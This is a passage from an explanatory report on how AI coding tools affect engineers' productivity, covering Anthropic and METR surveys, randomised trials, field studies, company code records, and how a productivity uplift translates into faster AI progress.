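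speed uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift on new tasks

The figure for old tasks is too low because it leaves out what people gain by moving their time to work that AI has made faster, and the figure for new tasks is too high because it is calculated as if somebody without AI would have chosen the same tasks. The order holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose tasks for their value. If the engineer builds the map mainly because it is fun, her value uplift could fall below 1.5.

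The three figures can differ a lot even if nobody does frivolous work. In one of METR's examples, a document takes an hour, a pull request takes five hours, and AI cuts the pull request to one hour. The engineer needs a balance of both, so METR measures value by multiplying the number of documents by the number of pull requests and taking the square root of the result. In ten hours, she used to produce five documents and one pull request, and now she produces five of each. The speed uplift is 1.67 on her old tasks and 3 on her new ones, and the value uplift is 2.24.

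The terms serial and parallel labour acceleration come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responds to the system card. Serial acceleration means that staff do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. Fourfold parallel acceleration is worth much less than fourfold serial acceleration, because four people have to divide up the work and keep each other informed, while one person working four times faster does not. The share of work done by AI is the easiest figure to misread. AI doing 90% of the work does not necessarily make people ten times as productive. The shop's engineer handed 86% of her work to an agent, and her productivity gain was far smaller than that.

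### What did Anthropic ask its staff?

Greenblatt complained that the system card gave almost no details of the survey and left the meaning of "productivity uplift" unclear. If it means serial labour acceleration, 4x would mean that Anthropic would do equally well with no AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast without tiring. Greenblatt thinks an uplift that large is very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess is about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering alone. He also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would put it closer to 1.5x than 4x.

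The difference greatly affects his forecasts. If he came to believe in a serial acceleration of 4x, his median estimate for the arrival of what he calls an Automated Coder would drop from four years away to about 1.3, mostly because he would conclude that today's models are more advanced than he had thought.

In June 2026, Anthropic described a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the possible biases or the exact definition. It still found the overall claim plausible, and wrote that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

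The wording about projects helps because it excludes things like the order map. But people can also do low-value work within a project they would have done anyway. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that people there now redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. A respondent might well count that as more output on the same project.

Amdahl's law gives another reason to doubt that 4x describes the whole job. Even if AI made part of the work instant, a fourfold speed-up of the old working week would require that part to be at least three quarters of it:

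1 / (1 − p) = 4, so p = 0.75

A fourfold gain is possible for somebody who used to write code nearly all day, but it is hard to believe for a typical researcher, who also has to choose experiments, wait for them and discuss the results. Respondents were probably thinking mostly about the parts of their work that they do with Claude.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months.

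METR asked respondents one question about speed and three about value. One value question was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. Another was how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was about fractions of value.

The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. For the one value question that covered several years, the median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026, and a predicted 2.5x by March 2027.

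METR had predicted that the speed figure would be higher and was surprised that the difference wasn't larger. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of the week building an unimportant website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the other 90% of the week is unchanged, those four hours alone raise the speed uplift to 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9.

The answers were only moderately consistent. METR designed the question about fractions so that its answers would be roughly the reciprocal of the answers about months, but the two differed noticeably. It also expected higher numbers for copies than for months, since several people can't share work perfectly, but didn't clearly find them. METR flagged suspicious answers, such as working hours that added up to 150% or more of the available time, or having used agents for longer than language models. It gave each respondent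 points for these flags and removed the ten worst of the original 359 responses. About two thirds of respondents had at least one flag, although many were minor.

METR then examined the claims of the seven people who had reported a value uplift of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents with abilities that didn't match what METR knows about agents. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the amount of output rather than its value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

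METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew of METR's earlier finding, covered in the next section, that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Alternatively, they may have given that finding too much weight, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff were more realistic, which would mean the other groups' medians are too high.

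The sample is another reason for caution. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while METR's staff and their acquaintances responded far more often. People who finish a long survey about AI probably have stronger views on it than most. About 70% of respondents were paid, $200 on average, which may have brought in some less enthusiastic people. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and partly because an employee's extra work mostly benefits the employer.

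The respondents weren't Anthropic staff and generally didn't have Mythos Preview, so the results can't directly correct Anthropic's figure. But the results show that people who report a 3x uplift in speed typically report a much smaller uplift in value.

### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

Seven months before the poll, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Its best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive. One in seven reported that their productivity had more than doubled.

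They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. If this average can be multiplied by the average share of their work done with Claude (59%), the extra work was about 16% of all their work. This extra work included dashboards and other nice-to-have tools, but also documentation, tests and small repairs that people had put off. Some of it is valuable, so not all of it should be subtracted from the gain.

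For most kinds of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks they did with Claude, usually because its code needed cleaning up or was hard to understand. The smallest gains were in design and planning. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, though they may have differed on whether work that needs a quick check counts as fully delegated.

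The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the respondent's name and team, which may have discouraged some people from admitting that the company's product didn't help them. It also asks about the previous year's use in bands of 20 percentage points, so the average of 28% is less precise than it looks.

Taken at face value, the two surveys suggest that the productivity boost Anthropic's staff got from AI rose from 1.5x to 4x between August 2025 and March 2026. Some of that rise must be real, because Mythos Preview is a much stronger model. But the same person can give different numbers in the same week when asked a general question about a productivity boost and when asked to compare with having no AI at all. METR's respondents, who answered one question about both dates, reported a smaller rise over a full year.

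### Estimates from work transcripts

An evaluator can avoid asking people at all by looking at what they did with an agent. METR collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each one and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would have needed for the successful parts. METR told it not to count failed or abandoned work, or time spent setting up the agents. The time with AI was the number of ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message:

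time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

The factor ranged from about 1.5x to 13x between the seven people. METR calls it a soft upper bound on their real gain in productivity, for several reasons:

- People choose to use Claude Code on the tasks where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their work.
- Some of the tasks had little value. For one person, METR checked eight pull requests, and the ones they wouldn't have done without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.
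- Staff specialise, so they would have done their usual tasks faster than a generic experienced engineer.
- In most of the 34 cases where METR had a human estimate for comparison, the model's estimate was higher. The two typically differed by a factor of two or three.

Time spent only reading the agent's output doesn't count as time with AI either, which raises the factor further. When METR asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made that day's work, every answer was lower than the figure from their transcripts.

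The person with the highest factor kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the averages for the other six ranged from about 1 to 1.5. Running agents side by side may raise productivity in a way that studies of one task at a time miss, or it may lead people to start less important jobs to keep the agents busy. METR couldn't tell which from the transcripts.

Even if the speedup on AI-assisted tasks is correct, the uplift for the whole day depends on whether the share of time spent on those tasks is measured with AI or before it. METR describes a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at 4x speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours, so METR calculates an overall uplift of 2.5x. This is the speed uplift on new tasks, meaning the work the researcher does with AI available. If the researcher had also spent half of an eight-hour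 day coding before AI, the same 4x speedup would have shortened that day to five hours, an uplift of 1.6x.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, so the company also has to estimate what a gain in productivity does to that pace. Greenblatt does it in two steps. The first combines the work of the staff with the computing power they have for experiments:

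research progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If staff work four times faster with the same computers, research goes only 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times faster, because they spend more of their time waiting for experiments.

The second step allows for the fact that better research is only one source of better models. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to it and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up:

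AI progress = 2/3 × research progress + 1/3

For a labour acceleration of 4x, this gives about 1.75x. To double AI progress, research would have to go 2.5 times faster, which takes a labour acceleration of about 5.3x. By this calculation, Anthropic would be close to its own threshold if its staff's answers were literally true.

Anthropic's estimate is very different. It wrote that doubling overall progress through this channel would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40x. It didn't give the exponent behind that estimate, but Greenblatt's formula implies one:

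40^x = 2.5, so x = ln 2.5 / ln 40 ≈ 0.25

If Anthropic doesn't set aside a third of progress for larger training runs, the exponent is even lower, at about 0.19.

Greenblatt is unsure of his exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies both steps of his formula to three values of labour acceleration: his guess of 1.55x, the 2x at the top of METR's range for value, and Anthropic's 4x.

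| Exponent on labour | AI progress at 1.55x | AI progress at 2x | AI progress at 4x | Labour acceleration needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (implied by Anthropic's estimate) | 1.08x | 1.13x | 1.28x | 39x |
| 0.3 | 1.09x | 1.15x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's best guess) | 1.18x | 1.31x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.24x | 1.42x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

If the labour acceleration is 2x or less, none of these exponents brings Anthropic near a doubling, so the dispute about the formula matters little in practice for now. If it is 4x, whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on the exponent. At 0.7, Mythos Preview would already have crossed it.

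Anthropic argues that the effect is small because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It also expects returns to research effort to diminish over time, while Greenblatt's formula describes the pace at one moment and deliberately leaves this out. A company that wants to know whether a doubling would last therefore has good reason to use a lower exponent than his. But faster staff can also make better use of the computers they have, for example by finding bugs before they spoil a long experiment.

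Greenblatt finds it very hard to believe that 40x serial labour acceleration would only double progress. By his account, the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, another research group, would require about 8x for a doubling. He suggests, more charitably, that Anthropic may have meant that progress might double when the result of its survey, which mostly records impressions, is 40x. That may well be what Anthropic meant, but then the survey result isn't a measure of labour acceleration and shouldn't be used in a formula that requires one.

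### Starting from the amount of code

Kwa gets an estimate without relying on what staff believe about their productivity. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model:

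researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift barely changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so producing eight times the code requires coding to be about 23 times faster, and the uplift is 2.75x. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, so coding needs to be only about five times faster, and the uplift is 2.9x. Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI helps less with the most important code. His central estimate is about 2.5x, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

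The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to about 2x. It would fall further if people are writing a lot of barely useful code, or coding more because they enjoy it. But AI probably helps somewhat with other parts of the job, which would raise the estimate.

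Kwa calculates that an uplift of about 3.5x would double the pace of research and development. His figure is lower than Greenblatt's 5.3x because he leaves out the second step, though he uses the same exponent, so his figure is for research alone. With both steps, an uplift of 2.5x would make AI progress about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's staff could therefore be getting more than twice as much done while the company remained well below its threshold.

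Anthropic has repeated that verdict for newer models. In June 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, it described AI's help as "well short of" a sustained doubling and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. It based this on productivity estimates and records of use and output. It has published only some of this evidence, citing competition. In July, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5. Anthropic did not explain in either statement why a doubling would take 40x.

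Anthropic could clear up much of the dispute by publishing the exponent it uses and asking its staff about value as well as speed. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity about value, since they see the results of many engineers' work. Greenblatt would rather hear from the employees who best understand the different definitions, even if they aren't a representative sample. Asking both groups would take little effort, and a large difference between their answers would be informative.

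## What do experiments and field studies find about engineers' productivity with AI?

Experiments and field studies have found everything from a slowdown to a doubling of output. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had saved them time. By April 2026, developers at a company that pushed its staff to use AI were submitting about twice as many code changes as before. These results are compatible because the studies covered different tools, people and kinds of work. AI probably speeds up most engineers now, but the size of the speedup has become harder to measure, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

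### Randomising tasks or people

When an engineer finishes a job quickly with AI, the AI may have helped, or she may have used it only because the job was easy. Random assignment removes this selection effect. Researchers can randomise by task, so that chance decides whether an engineer may use AI on each one, or by person, so that each engineer uses AI for everything or for nothing.

Randomising by task needs far fewer people, because every developer works both ways and a slow one slows both sides of the comparison. With n developers doing m tasks each, the standard error of the estimated effect is roughly:

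by task: √(4w² / (n × m))

by person: √(4(b² + w²/m) / n)

Suppose 16 developers do 15 tasks each, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of time is 0.5 between developers' typical times and 0.7 between one developer's tasks. The standard error is then 0.09 if the trial randomises tasks and 0.27 if it randomises people. A trial that randomised people would need about 138 developers to be as precise as one that randomised tasks.

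Randomising by task shows how AI changes the time needed for work that somebody has already defined, but not what engineers gain by choosing different work or by running agents on several tasks at once. Randomising by person can show those gains if researchers measure everything each developer produces. Neither design fully captures the extra reviewing that AI users create for their colleagues. Researchers would have to randomise whole teams to measure that.

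Most early experiments found that AI helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites a speed-up of 56% in one trial and 21% in another inside a company. But in the trial with the 56% speed-up, developers built a very basic web server to pass tests they could see. Few engineers do such work for a living, and the model had probably been trained on a lot of similar code.

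In other trials, researchers gave engineers AI to use in their normal jobs and counted their output. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), field experiments by Cui and colleagues found an average gain of 26%, with larger gains for recent hires. But Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, note that some field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests. Output counts can also rise without more work getting done, if AI leads developers to write longer code or split the same work into smaller pieces.

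### The slowdown in early 2025

METR's first trial avoided that problem by fixing the tasks before randomizing them and by measuring how long they took. The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, with an average of five years and 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) on the project they worked on. Each listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, splitting up anything that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they didn't have to use AI.

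The developers completed 246 tasks, recorded their screens and reported their own working times, including changes after review. METR paid them $150 an hour. The measure was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

AI increased completion time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder. METR used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

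The table converts the forecasts and results into minutes, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 whether or not they could use AI. They could tell which tasks would take long, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time, and doing the work barely changed their minds. One reason may be that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who has just finished one with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it.

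In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may explain why it felt faster.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

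- The developers expected too much of AI, so they probably used it on tasks where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on tasks they were more familiar with.
- The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of what it generated, and most reported making major changes to its code.
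- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

These explanations are tentative, because 246 tasks are too few to test all 21 separately. METR found evidence against some of the simpler ones, such as an unfamiliar editor, outdated models or developers breaking the rules. It was less sure whether lack of practice explained the slowdown, but developers who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount.

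One participant maintains an open-source imitation of a web browser, with about a million lines of code. He completed 19 tasks over a month of weekends. With AI allowed, a job he had expected to take half an hour took more than four hours. The agent's new tests didn't follow the project's style, despite many examples in neighbouring folders. Another model produced long arguments for a constant that wasn't in the official web standard. He still found some repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything had become a kind of game. His estimates were sometimes far off without AI too, so one developer's bad experiences can't establish a slowdown.

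Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, and consider it compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The result is also dated, because the tools are now much better. The evidence that developers can overestimate their gains from AI is less dated. The developers in the study believed that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when the measured figure was 0.84. Applying the same ratio to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported would give about 2.7x, but there is no reason to expect people to be wrong by the same factor with different tools.

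### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, many of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time taken when AI was allowed:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
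|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the second trial suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than its figures suggest. It calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up.

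The first problem was recruitment. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost many of the people who expected AI to help them most. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

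Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers never submit to the trial. Suppose AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of 100 equally long tasks and by 60% on the other 40, saving 27% overall. If developers withhold 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the trial correctly measures the saving on the remaining 70, but that saving is only 13%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This undermines the randomisation. If developers mostly abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the average time without AI goes down and AI appears to save less time than it does.

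The measured effect of AI also depends on what counts as working time. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. If the task would take 45 minutes by hand, using AI takes 33% longer from start to finish but 56% less of the developer's own time. Developers who worked this way told METR they found it hard to report their time.

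Some developers also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, or reported differences in code quality. These differences could bias the result in either direction, whereas the missing developers and tasks most likely make AI look less useful than it is. METR thinks this selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI, whose results would be the most informative.

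METR's published data offer some support for this explanation. A reanalysis found that AI cut the time taken by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. So the tasks that developers would be most tempted to withhold may well be those where AI saves the most. The estimated savings also varied between developers, reaching 25% for one. When the reanalysis assumed that half the sample was missing and resembled the most favourable results, the estimated saving rose to about 20%. This is only a rough guide, because the one-hour cut-off came from trying several options and the reanalysis didn't focus on measuring uncertainty.

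METR has considered several new study designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the work would be less like their real jobs. Randomly assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would also remove the choice of tasks, but even fewer keen AI users would agree to a period with no AI at all.

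### A company that set out to double its output

Observational studies avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI, but researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. The company placed no limits on the use of its AI coding tools, mainly Cursor and then Claude Code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

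At one company, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31. But the company changed in other ways during that year, and the developers who adopted AI early had already been far more productive than their colleagues.

He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record, and then with colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same month. This method is called difference-in-differences:

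effect = (adopter's output after / before) / (colleagues' output after / before)

For example, if an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the colleagues go from 20 to 22, the effect is 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36. The method assumes that without AI, the adopter's output would have changed in the same proportion as the colleagues' did.

The study's preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when developers first adopted AI, then kept growing as they used it more. But producing more also leads developers to use AI more, so AI may not have caused all of this later growth. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%, and the lower estimates are not clearly different from zero.

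There is little sign that developers split their work into more pull requests, although a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and fixes and new features increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Developers worked slightly more days, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. The smaller gain in older projects is consistent with METR's first trial, where developers worked on mature projects. However, the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the whole difference.

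Reviewing became the bottleneck, because the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that measure doesn't capture code that works and will be hard to maintain later.

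### From code to product

The slow page at the online shop will load faster only after the shop releases the new version. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, to see how much of the extra code was released. They looked at autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

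The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison, because many may have used AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Output | Compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
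| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The 180% rise in commits therefore goes with only a 30% rise in releases, the packaged versions that people can install. At each stage, somebody has to combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, such as reviewing the code or deciding what to release. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula for how much of a gain passes on to the next stage:

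gain at the next stage = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which output rises at the earlier stage, θ is how strongly the next stage depends on that output rather than on human effort, and σ is how easily output and effort can replace each other. When σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law with θ and A in place of p and s. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means that extra code is an even poorer substitute for human effort than in Amdahl's law.

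If θ is one half, twice as much code gives 21% more output at the next stage. Ten times as much gives 26%, which is also the limit for any amount of code, whereas the limit under Amdahl's law would be a doubling. But the formula holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Engineers who spend less time writing code can spend more on reviewing and testing it, so a company that reorganises its work could gain more than these figures suggest.

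The gains shrink further once software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, but the data can't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies build for their own staff, where an improvement can be valuable without a new release or any downloads.

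### What field studies cannot attribute to AI

Developers often start using a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so their output might have risen without it. To test their method, Demirer and colleagues applied it to two coding products that don't use AI and found very small effects. Such a burst of work is therefore less likely to explain the large gains from AI, but keen adopters may still differ from others in ways their past activity doesn't show.

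At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who already created at least two pull requests a week were more likely to try the AI agent Copilot CLI than those who created none. Coworkers' use had an even stronger influence. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were using it as when none were. A team with many users may also have a better manager or newer code, and a simple comparison of users with non-users would credit AI with the effects of those advantages.

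Researchers also struggle to separate the effect of better models from everything else that changes in the same months. A study by He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of three Claude releases on output. As a check, the researchers added a made-up release date in August 2025, when none of the three came out, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones. They concluded that they couldn't attribute the gain to any particular model.

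Demirer and colleagues average the percentage changes of individual developers, which can overstate the growth in total commits. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. The effects were larger for less active developers, so total commits probably rose by less than the 180% average.

### How to read a productivity study

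Before comparing two results, a reader should check five things:

- **Who took part?** METR's second trial lost many of AI's keenest users, while He and colleagues studied a company that had set out to use AI as much as possible. They regard their own estimates as an upper bound for the industry.
- **Which tasks?** METR's first trial covered programming tasks of up to about two hours and left out meetings, planning and other work.
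- **Which tools, and when?** Autocomplete in 2022 and an agent in 2026 are both "AI", but they do very different work. The date of the data matters more than the date of publication.
- **Which outcome?** Time, pull requests, releases and customers' use can all change by different amounts, and none of them directly measures value.
- **Compared with what?** Microsoft's engineers merged about 24% more pull requests after they adopted command-line agents in early 2026. They already had other AI tools, so the figure is the gain from adding agents and not the gain from AI as a whole.

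### Why a speed-up does not reveal a level

A slowdown doesn't show that a model is worse than a junior engineer. If a senior engineer at the shop knows exactly how to fix the slow page, explaining the problem to a good junior and checking the fix may take her longer than fixing it herself. That wouldn't mean the junior is unfit for the job. The developers in METR's study were in much the same position as the senior engineer, because they were working on code they had known for years.

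A speed-up shows how much AI helps engineers, but it is also poor evidence of the level at which AI could work without them. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by about 40%, even though it only suggests code as a developer types and could not do an engineer's job. At the company that aimed to double its output, AI raised the number of pull requests by 27% for engineers below senior level, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant.

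A trial could come closer by adding human assistants. Some engineers would work alone, some with a model, and some with a colleague of known level who took on the same tasks the others gave to the model. If the model helped as much as a mid-career colleague did, it would meet the standard OpenAI set for its High threshold. The result would still apply to the model only as an assistant.

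## Do companies' own records show AI doing engineers' work?

Records from companies that build AI show it doing engineers' work. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI R&D in August 2026. That month, OpenAI's research staff ran more than three hours of agent work for every hour they worked themselves. People still chose the problems and often had to step in. It is harder to tell whether this activity makes AI improve faster, and the best evidence on that dates from November 2026.

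Work records avoid several problems with tests and surveys. Every merged change and every session with an agent leaves a dated record, so an analyst can study the work people did, including parts that no benchmark could score. Engineers don't have to guess how much faster AI made them, and they don't have to agree to work without it, as they did in METR's trials. But records don't show what would have happened without AI, and the companies decide which records outsiders see.

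### How much of the code does AI write?

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google has said that AI writes 75% of its new code. The share of code is the weakest measure companies publish, because it depends on how they count and lines of code are a poor measure of work.

Anthropic counts lines merged into its production code. Its leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure for production code is conservative, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. People may therefore write much less than a fifth of the code.

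Even so, an agent that writes 80% of the code doesn't necessarily do 80% of the engineer's work. The online shop's engineer used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week on coding. If every line took equally long, an agent that wrote 80% of them would do 12.8 hours of her work, or 32% of her week. But if the lines she still writes are the hardest and used to take half of her coding time, the agent does only eight hours of her work. If she then spends three hours instructing it and reviewing its code, she saves five hours, or 12.5% of her week.

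AI also adds code that nobody would have written by hand. For every 100 lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic in 2024, 800 were merged in the second quarter of 2026, and Claude wrote at least 640 of them. Even if 100 of Claude's lines replaced all of the original 100, the other 540 would be extra. So at least 84% of Claude's code doesn't replace anything that engineers used to write, unless the same job now takes more lines.

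Some of the extra code is very useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites this as work that wouldn't have been done otherwise, so the four years aren't a measure of time saved, but users of the API still got a better product.

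### From lines of code to hours of work

Epoch AI measured work in engineer time, a better unit than lines of code. It analysed the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated how long one experienced engineer without AI would have needed to do the work each contributor merged each day.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how many hours a pull request would take an engineer, based on its description, its commit messages and a sample of the changed code. Epoch AI told the models to assume the engineer already knew the codebase, so the estimates should be closer to a maintainer's hours than to those of METR's newcomers. Epoch AI then divided the median of the three estimates evenly among the days on which the contributor had committed work to that pull request, and added up each person's hours for each day.

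The results below are for 41 core contributors. A contributor-day is one day of one person's merged work.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unaided work | At least 24 hours of unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

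AI's contribution is hardest to doubt on the days in the last column, because nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day. The 2.0% in the first row represents only two days, and the share stayed at or below 1% for the rest of 2025, so the clear rise began in 2026. Even then, three quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours of work.

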